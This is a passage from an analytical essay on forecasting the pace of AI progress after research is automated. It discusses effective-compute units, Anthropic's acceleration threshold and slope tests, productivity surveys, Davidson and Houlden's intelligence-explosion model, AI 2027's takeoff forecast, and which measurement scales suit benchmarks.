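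The company would also find it harder to recognise such improvements. A method that barely helps in small experiments may be very valuable in a large training run, and large runs are the hardest for a company short of compute to repeat.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the gains at 2023 levels are extrapolated over five further orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test post-training, and took their figure for better data from the literature. Epoch AI's author suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress, noting that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If so, an automated company could make better training data without much larger runs. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make new improvements available. A company that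 automates its research with far more compute than anyone had in 2017 might still have many of these to find, in which case the slow progress at 10¹⁸ operations would be a poor guide to its pace.

Scale dependence also makes effective compute ambiguous as a unit. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. As developers scale up a series of these models, their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. A gain of six OOMs over the methods of 2012 could therefore be a much smaller gain over the methods a company was using the day before it automated its research.

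A new paradigm, meaning a kind of AI that uses compute in a fundamentally different way, can make the unit useless. If each doubling of compute under a new method added as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today, ten doublings would be 3 OOMs of actual compute but 30 OOMs in today's terms. If today's methods could never reach the new capability, no finite amount of compute used with them would be equivalent.

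Years of progress are a somewhat better unit, because they don't require imagining old methods run on impossible amounts of compute. But 30 OOMs at 15× a year is about 25 years, and nobody can say confidently what 25 more years at the pace of 2025 would have produced. The unit works for changes about as large as those in the past progress it is based on.

### Reinforcement learning and the recent pace

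The record contains one large change of method, the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models since late 2024. Forethought considers this probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. At a growth rate of 15× a year, that is a one-time gain of about ten months of ordinary progress.

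The initial jump doesn't explain why progress stayed faster afterwards. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute, so developers could scale it up without adding much to the total. In the earlier example of o1-preview and o3, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubled total training compute. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. A company would need almost two and a half years to reach that total if its training compute grew fivefold a year, and more than four years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

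If the recent pace came mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning while it used a small share of training compute, progress should slow once that share is large. Greenblatt guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, which would mean that much of this early scaling was over by early 2025. Yet the ECI frontier has kept rising at about 14 points a year, and the newest models are above that trend. The slowdown, if it comes, will be later than the simplest version of this argument predicts.

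Developers may have found other ways to sustain progress. They spend billions of dollars on data, including new environments for models to practise in, which can make reinforcement learning more effective without more compute. They can also get more practice from the same hardware. Much of the compute used in reinforcement learning goes to generating practice attempts, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Kwa, in his model for METR, notes that developers have already scaled pretraining, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute that models use while answering. He thinks one or two more such dimensions could be enough to keep progress going. That is plausible given the history, but a forecast that relies on it assumes discoveries nobody has made yet.

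The gains from reinforcement learning may depend on scale. A model learns from its successes, so it must solve a problem occasionally before it can improve, and small models tend to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. Forethought thinks the gains probably depend strongly on scale, but knows of no experiment that settles the question. If they do, larger pretraining runs would make further reinforcement learning worthwhile, and a company with frozen compute would miss part of that benefit.

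When a forecast is in years of progress, it is hard to decide what the baseline pace would have been. Suppose the frontier would have risen by 14 ECI points a year for two more years and then by 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. Five years of progress would then be 2 × 14 + 3 × 6 = 46 points, instead of 70 at a constant 14. Under Greenblatt's definition of the unit, 46 would be the right number, even though the pace was higher in the year he wrote.

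## How much AI speeds up its own development

A forecaster who counts in years of progress has to estimate AI's contribution to its own development twice. The forecaster uses the first estimate to correct the rate of progress taken from the past record, and the second to judge how many years of progress automated researchers will make.

### Adding up a changing speed-up

In the Redwood Research example with full automation at the start of 2028, progress during 2027 averages three times the baseline pace. In practice the speed-up would probably rise during the year as the models improved. The general rule is to add it up over time:

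years of progress = ∫ a(t) dt

Here a(t) is the speed-up factor at time t. Suppose it is 1.5 in the first quarter of 2027, then 2, 3.5 and 5 in the next three quarters. Each quarter contributes its factor times 0.25 years of progress, so the total for 2027 is 12/4 = 3 years, about 70% of it in the second half of the year.

The speedup has to be averaged over time, not over progress. Suppose AI crosses half of the median-to-best gap at twice the baseline pace and the other half at six times the baseline pace. If the whole gap is worth three years of baseline progress, the slow half takes nine months and the fast half takes three, so the average speedup over the year is 3. Averaging over progress gives 4, and using that figure would underestimate the number of gaps AI crosses in the following year by a quarter.

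The same rule applies to the forecast. Greenblatt's five years of progress could come from a speed-up that starts at 3 and rises to 7, or from one that starts at 8 and falls as improvements become harder to find. The number of gaps is the sum for the forecast period divided by the sum for the crossing. This generalises the formula N = Y/(aT).

An error in the baseline cancels out if it affects the past and future speed-up estimates equally. If the true baseline were half as fast as the forecaster believed, the speed-up would be 6 during the crossing and 10 afterwards, and the ratio would still be 5/3. But forecasters estimate the past speed-up from benchmark scores and surveys, and the future one from models of how research works, so the two estimates may have different errors.

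Greenblatt expects faster progress after automation if automation comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly predicts that if automation comes as late as 2045, progress afterwards will be slower. One plausible reason is that a company that automates its research while its compute is still growing several-fold a year benefits from that growth as well as from the work of its automated researchers.

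If AI automates research gradually, full automation arrives sooner but speeds up progress less when it arrives, because much of the acceleration has already happened. In Greenblatt's example, the pace rises from three times the baseline to five times, an increase of two thirds. If AI had given no help until it could do everything, full automation would not have arrived until the start of 2030, and the pace would then have jumped fivefold.

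### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists capabilities that would call for stronger protections, including AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The February 2026 version described this as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean a doubling of either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

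Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates the difference with a baseline year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 81-fold a year (9 × 9). With Greenblatt's baseline of 15-fold a year, doubling the rate would give 225-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would increase growth much less, because research also needs compute.

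The April version compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds the condition that the pace must be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on some index, and slower growth in compute would now reduce this to 7, but AI's help brings it back to 14. This satisfies the comparison in the April version, because AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but not the one in the July version, because 14 points a year is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, with AI's help offsetting the slowdown, whereas the threshold is supposed to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.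 Anthropic admits that this has been hard to define.

The speed-up factor for the gap calculation is 1 in this example, because the baseline pace already includes the old growth in compute and progress is no faster than before. A forecaster correcting the record therefore needs to divide the observed pace by the baseline pace, even if AI is doing half the work of maintaining the observed pace.

### The slope-ratio test

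Anthropic measures how much the pace of its models' progress has changed using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines public benchmarks with internal ones. It fits one line to its models' scores up to a chosen release and another to the scores from that release on, then divides the newer slope by the older one. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

Anthropic included this analysis in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

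Moving the break by a few months thus more than doubled the estimate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out only two months apart, so a change of one point in the later model's score changes the slope by about six points a year. The slope is just as sensitive to the release date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have taken three months instead of two, and the slope would have been a third lower.

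A steadier measure is how far a model scores above the trend line for earlier models. Anthropic later fitted a line to eight of its models, ending with Opus 4.6, and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

A five-month lead isn't a speed-up factor. If later models are also five months ahead, Anthropic made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. If the pace has permanently doubled, the lead grows by another 13.6 points every year. Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line, but this is weak evidence that the jump was temporary, because Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview and Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview.

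### What caused the jump

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers several explanations for Mythos Preview's performance. It may be a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, since its models had been behind on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Todd notes that the model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. The models may have learned general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks. Or AI may have helped Anthropic's researchers make progress three times as fast. Todd finds chance, catching up and extra compute the most plausible explanations.

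Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index, which seems to support the idea of catching up. But a reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they don't measure the model independently. They only compare it with OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Anthropic's.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. It gave some details to external reviewers but kept the rest secret, so other people can't check this conclusion. Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the change in slope, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this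 gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Later system cards have been less informative about the cause. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5's capabilities as on the expected trendline. In July it judged that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI and was not close to replacing its researchers. It made a similar judgement in the September card for Mythos 5.1, rating the model well below its human researchers and engineers. These statements are compatible with a speed-up factor well above 1, such as METR's central estimate of about 2 for Anthropic, because a model can speed up researchers while falling far short of replacing them, and the trendline can itself have become steeper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*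 headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", was unconvinced by Anthropic's assessment in its November system card.

The cause of a speedup matters more for forecasting than for measuring past progress. If the pace really doubled for a year, that year contained two years of progress at the earlier pace, whether the cause was AI's help, a larger training run or a good idea. But a company can't repeat a one-off increase in compute every year, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve, so only the speedup from AI's help is evidence about the pace after AI development is fully automated.

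### Why faster work brings less than proportional progress

Another way to estimate the speed-up is to ask how much more productive AI makes researchers and then calculate the effect on progress. Anthropic polled its technical staff on Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about 4 times their productivity without AI. For Opus 4.6, two months earlier, the median was 2 times and the mean was 2.5 times.

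Greenblatt thinks the answer depends greatly on what "productivity" means. His preferred measure is what he calls serial labour acceleration. Imagine that everyone at the company could do everything faster, including meetings and thinking, but had to work without AI. The acceleration is 4 if the company would be indifferent between that and its present situation when the factor is 4. Other measures give larger numbers for the same amount of help:

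- A company might compare itself with one that had four times as many employees. Extra employees are worth much less than faster ones.
- Employees might estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Some of that work may be of low value, and they would not have done it at all without AI.
- A company might count the share of work that AI does. If AI does 90% of it, this is worth far less than having every employee work ten times faster.

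Output can also be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code is only one part of research.

To get from labour to progress, Greenblatt uses a rough formula:

speed-up of algorithmic progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

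The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so a company with four times as much of both would progress four times as fast. With four times the labour but the same compute, it would progress only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, because researchers who write code four times faster still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Part of AI progress doesn't come from research at all. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which go on growing at the same rate however fast the researchers work. The overall speed-up is therefore

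2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

He is unsure of the exponent on labour and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the effect of a fourfold labour speed-up in each case.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× |

Doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3x by Greenblatt's formula and, as he understands it, about 8x in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. In Greenblatt's formula, that would mean an exponent of only about 0.25. He doubts that the true exponent is anywhere near so low, unless Anthropic meant that its survey doesn't measure labour speed-up in his sense.

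There is good reason to discount the survey, which was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses from people who chose to take part. Todd also notes that METR had earlier found software engineers greatly overestimating how much AI helped them. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview sped up labour by a factor of about 1.55, which by his formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd gets the same 1.2 from a labour speed-up of 1.6. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before.

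These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate of 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have had to raise labour speed from 1.55 to over 5 within about half a year to cause the doubling by itself. It seems more likely that other causes, such as larger training runs, produced part of the doubling, or that the true speed-up is nearer 1.1, the bottom of METR's range. METR's figure is more relevant to a forecaster correcting the record because it is an estimate of the pace itself, while the labour estimates are more useful for judging how much of that pace comes from AI.

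In principle, the same formula could predict the pace after full automation. Greenblatt guesses that automated researchers would work at about 50 times human speed. If that were the only change, algorithms would improve 50^0.55 = 8.6 times as fast. With training compute frozen, overall progress would be two thirds of this, or 5.7 years of progress per year, close to his median of five. But he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. With larger increases, the shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress much more than the formula implies. The result also applies only to the moment just after automation, before improvements become harder to find.

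### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after that moment. They start with an AI company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They keep compute constant, and they assume that nobody pauses the research to understand it or check that it is safe. Software then improves according to

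dS/dt = k · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is compute for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent α plays the same role as Greenblatt's 0.55. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Because AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so L grows in step with S while C stays the same. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling of S speeds up research by a factor of 2^(λα) through the extra labour and slows it by a factor of 2^β because the easy improvements are gone. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio of the two exponents the returns to research:

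r = λα/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If λα is 0.5, for example, each doubling of software takes about 6% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 16% more when r is 0.7.

If r is above 1, the equation alone implies that software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by setting a ceiling and lowering r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, well before progress itself ends. Measured in orders of magnitude, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6.

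| Input | Range | Median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2–32× | 8× | Surveys of AI researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple formula for research output |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | Past growth in research effort compared with the resulting gains in software |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6–16 OOMs | about 10 OOMs | Efficiency of human learning, plus guesses about what could exceed it |

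The distance to the ceiling is the least certain of these. If the first fully automated research system took 10²⁸ operations to train, Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. The rest of the distance comes from possible gains beyond human learning, such as better data, and they acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork.

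They express the results in years of overall progress at the recent pace. They assume that software and compute have each produced half of that progress. With compute frozen, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year. They ran many simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The next table gives their results. It also gives the odds if software progress stayed at its initial pace and never approached a ceiling, calculated from their range for the initial speed-up.

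| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's result | Constant initial pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback from better AI and the approaching ceiling roughly offset each other, so the odds are almost the same as with a constant pace. A forecast of the first year therefore depends most on the estimate of the initial speed-up, which rests largely on surveys and judgement. The feedback matters more for short bursts. It doubles the chance of three years of progress within four months, and ten years of progress in four months would be impossible without it.

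Davidson and Houlden's results imply a median of roughly four years of progress in the first year. Greenblatt's median is five years, but he counts a 15-fold increase in effective compute as a year of progress, while they count a tenfold one. His median amounts to six orders of magnitude, which would be six years by their definition. However, they cautiously assume that compute stays constant, and any growth in compute during the year would add to their figure.

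The model leaves out the possibility of a radically new kind of AI, which could bring faster progress than any of the simulations, and the possibility that current methods stop working, which could stall progress soon after automation. Like Greenblatt's formula, it always assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that this substitution could sustain software progress for more than one order of magnitude, which would be only about a year of progress.

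### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

For the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how long humans alone would need between milestones, then divide those times by a multiplier, which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. Their forecast assumes that AI matches the best human coders in March 2027.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier at start and end | Forecast dates |
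|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | March to July 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | July to November 2027 |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | November 2027 to April 2028 |

The multiplier rises during each step, so dividing the years of human work by its starting value overestimates the time needed. The step from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one requires 19 years of human work, which would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. If the multiplier instead rises from 25 to 250, growing by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed, the step takes about three and a half months, close to the four months between the median dates.

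The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is much lower than the speed-up in coding itself, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. In a project where coding took half the time, even instant coding would only double the pace. They get a higher figure partly because they expect a company with abundant coding labour to set its priorities more flexibly across projects.

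Their 80% intervals are extremely wide, running from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

AI 2027's multiplier compares research with AI to research by a fixed group of people on fixed hardware. A year of that group's work produces much less progress than a year at the baseline pace, so the multiplier is not a speed-up factor in the sense used for years of progress.

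Davidson and Houlden estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of progress beyond full automation, which they roughly equate with the superhuman coder. On that estimate, AI 2027 fits six years of progress into eight months, a speed-up factor of 9. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead count 23 human-only years of progress (4 + 19) in the same eight months, an average multiplier of about 35. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

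A forecaster who used the multiplier instead of Y in the gap calculation would greatly overstate the result. If a company needed three years of progress to cross the median-to-best gap, a speed-up factor of 9 would take it across three more such gaps in a year. Using the multiplier of 35 would give almost twelve.

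## Why the answer depends on the scale of measurement

The 2.5 gaps in Greenblatt's first example are one length of time divided by another, so they mean that AI will keep improving for two and a half times as long as the crossing took. To conclude that it will improve two and a half times as *much*, a forecaster needs a scale on which every gap is the same size. Researchers disagree about whether any measure of AI capability has this property, and the choice of scale can change a forecast several hundredfold.

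### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure human sensation, which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle such disputes by asking how far one can change the numbers on a scale before it stops serving its purpose.

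An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a mineral ranks above the ones it can scratch. Geologists could replace the ranks 1, 2, 3 with 1, 50, 51 without losing any information, so the differences between the numbers have no meaning.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. An interval scale can be converted only by a formula of the form x′ = ax + b, where a > 0.

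A ratio scale also has a true zero, as scales of length and duration do. The only change of scale allowed is multiplication by a constant, which keeps ratios the same, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in feet as well as in metres.

Stevens also points out that if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values, it isn't an interval scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states his conclusion as the principle that people should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate scale replaces another. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that, as a rule for analysing data, this ignores decades of developments in statistics. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging scores that are really ordinal. But that is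 weaker support for counting gaps, because an average stays within the range of the data, while the gap calculation extends the scale well beyond it, where unequal units can cause much larger errors.

The type of scale depends on both the property and how it is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that the scratch test only ranks minerals by hardness, while other tests measure hardness on a ratio scale. So even if AI capability has no interval scale today, somebody may find one.

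### One set of data, several forecasts

In a hypothetical example, the median worker in a field has a time horizon of one hour, and the best worker has a horizon of 16 hours. An AI system has just matched the best worker, and a forecaster expects it to improve further by 2.5 times the gap between the median and best workers.

If hours are the right scale, one gap is 15 hours and the system will reach 16 + 2.5 × 15 = 53.5 hours. If the logarithm of hours is the right scale, one gap is a factor of 16, or four doublings. Two and a half gaps are then ten doublings, so the system will reach 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 hours. The table also includes the square root of hours, which preserves the order just as well.

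| Scale | Median | Best | One gap | Best plus 2.5 gaps | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 16 | 15 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Square root of hours | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11.5 | about 132 |
| Logarithm of hours (base 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | about 16,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the lowest forecast is a bit over a week of work and the highest is about eight years. All three rows use the same data, which give no reason to prefer one row over another.

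Measurements taken between the two endpoints can help the forecaster choose a scale. Suppose the system took two years to go from a horizon of 1 hour to one of 16 hours. A horizon of 4 hours after the first year would fit steady progress on a logarithmic scale, while 8.5 hours would fit steady progress in hours. The forecaster can then extend whichever trend was straight. But a straight trend shows only that equal steps on that scale have taken equal times, not that they are equal steps in ability.

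Real data have led people to opposite conclusions. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of its time horizons and reports exponential growth. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons themselves and places recent progress on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. The results differ partly because the paper's method minimises squared errors in raw time, so missing a ten-hour horizon by 20% counts 10,000 times as much as missing a six-minute horizon by 20%. The early models, which make the trend look exponential, therefore hardly affect the fit.

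Later measurements don't cleanly settle whether a linear or an exponential forecast is better, because scoring the forecasts also requires a choice of scale. In METR's revised series, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 minutes that November. Adding the same number of minutes every month would have given about 11 hours by November 2026, and continued doubling at the same rate would have given about 50. METR's actual figure was up to 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks. The exponential forecast was closer by ratio, since it was too high by a factor of 1.8 while the linear one was too low by a factor of 2.4. But the linear forecast was closer in hours, missing by 16 rather than 23.

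### The case that capability has no good scale

Lewis sets out the general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He distinguishes the link between a test score and the ability the test is meant to measure from the link between that ability and what people care about. Rankings carry over if both links are reasonably good, but the sizes of differences carry over only if both are almost exact. Someone who beats a classmate 6 to 4 on a maths test is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

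Benchmark scores fail at the first step, because a designer decides how many easy and hard questions to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* cites FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems, but the score doesn't show whether it became much better at mathematics or learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Lewis adds that the second step can mislead even if the test is well made. An autopilot is useless until it is right almost every time, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable at almost any success rate.

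**Elo ratings**, used in chess and in similar form on Codeforces, have meaningful intervals. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. But the chance of winning isn't the same as how much better one player is. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. If hiring were a rated contest, the same 10% difference in productivity would give Alice a huge lead with the first employer and a tiny one with the second.

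The gaps between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and test results. If the curve has a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a test, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal gains in capability. With a straight line, the third gain would be less than a third of the first. The data don't show which shape is right. Lewis points to a comparison in Epoch AI's own paper in which the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%.

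Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because when many tests overlap, the overall trend looks much the same whichever curve one picks. ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 even with the models' plain rank order. But rank order would be a terrible measure of progress, because if a company split one upgrade into a hundred small releases, the top rank would rise by 100 instead of 1. A high correlation with ECI therefore doesn't make a scale's units equal. ECI could likewise correlate highly with true capability, however defined, without having equal units.

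He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the fit can't distinguish faster progress from steeper curves. If the shapes can differ, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Time horizon looks like the best candidate because hours have a true zero and everyone understands them, and the Y-axis post makes an exception for it on these grounds. But Lewis finds that METR's horizons are close to an exponential function of a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

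He suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI. Perhaps the time a person needs grows exponentially with how far the task's difficulty exceeds the person's ability:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

If so, an AI model that masters one more unit of difficulty every year will have a horizon that grows tenfold every year, even though the model improves at a constant rate. Studies of test-takers give this assumption some support. Their completion times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, and a difference in ability tends to multiply a person's times by a constant factor. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code, although their familiarity with the code must explain much of the gap.

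Taking hours literally as capability also implies, oddly, that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, so the update added 426 minutes. These estimates are uncertain, and at an 80% success rate the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the odd result doesn't depend on these estimates, because anything that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in its whole previous history.

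This argument appeals to intuition, and Lewis concedes that intuitions about ability might be logarithmic, as hearing and vision roughly are. It is still a good reason not to measure the median-to-best gap in hours. It is a much weaker objection to extending the logarithm of the horizon, because on that scale Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is a large but not absurd update.

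### How much the replies rescue

Epoch AI maintains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that if AI progress is linear, ECI is much more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because ECI draws on more data of more kinds. Within the model, a given gain in ECI always multiplies the odds of success on a particular test by the same factor, though the factor differs from test to test.

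That makes ECI a reasonable convention for comparing gains among recent models, but a less convincing measure of how impressive those gains are. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by the later step. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for the older models unreliable. Either could be true, as could Lewis's explanation that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions and needn't match anyone's impressions.

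Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. For example, if the time horizon doubles every 5 points, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon 16 times longer. Forecasting research ability requires a similar conversion from ECI, which nobody has measured.

Another response is to predict something observable instead of an abstract capability score. Whitfill and colleagues do this when they forecast the date at which models complete month-long tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues give one forecast in both forms. Extending their trend by three years, to October 2028, adds 1.65 units of capability, or three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their conversion, the same gain makes the time horizon about 440 times longer. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same prediction sounds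 like steady progress in capability units and like an explosion in time horizons. Epoch AI offers a similar translation for ECI, with curves that show the score a model at a given ECI level should get on each benchmark.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* favours task length and revenue over comparisons with the brain, because the first two reflect what AI systems can do. Revenue is also observable, and its unit, the dollar, is the same at every point on the scale.

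Even an undisputed scale, such as revenue in dollars, doesn't determine how a trend will continue. Five more years of 4.1-fold annual growth would take the leading AI companies' combined revenue from its late-2025 level of $20 billion a year to about $23 trillion. Five more years of the same annual increase in dollars would bring it to about $96 billion, which is smaller by a factor of about 240.

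So later events can confirm or refute a prediction made in observable units, but the units don't settle what the prediction means. Lewis complains that forecasters who extend a trend "in its own terms" often postpone the question of what a year-long horizon would let AI do. A reader of his essay is more optimistic. The reader argues that even for temperature, no scale is right for every purpose, since removing one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage by choosing the outcome they need to predict and testing which measurements predict it. That seems the right approach for AI research too, but it requires many observed outcomes, and there are none for AI that is better than any human researcher.

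Some forecasters are reassured when different measures agree, as when Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its four. ECI didn't yet include METR's results when it launched, so its early agreement with the logarithm of the time horizon didn't come from shared data. The agreement makes it unlikely that either trend is a quirk of one set of tasks. It also means that a ratio between two gains will be about the same on both scales, which is useful to someone counting gaps.

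Agreement between scales doesn't make the units equal. If two scales agree, their exponentials also agree, but would give completely different sizes for the same gains. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon because this makes the trend roughly straight. The Y-axis post also suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence, because designers tend to build similar tests. Where the measures disagree, they disagree about size, as ECI and the time horizon do about the 2024 acceleration.

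### What survives a change of scale

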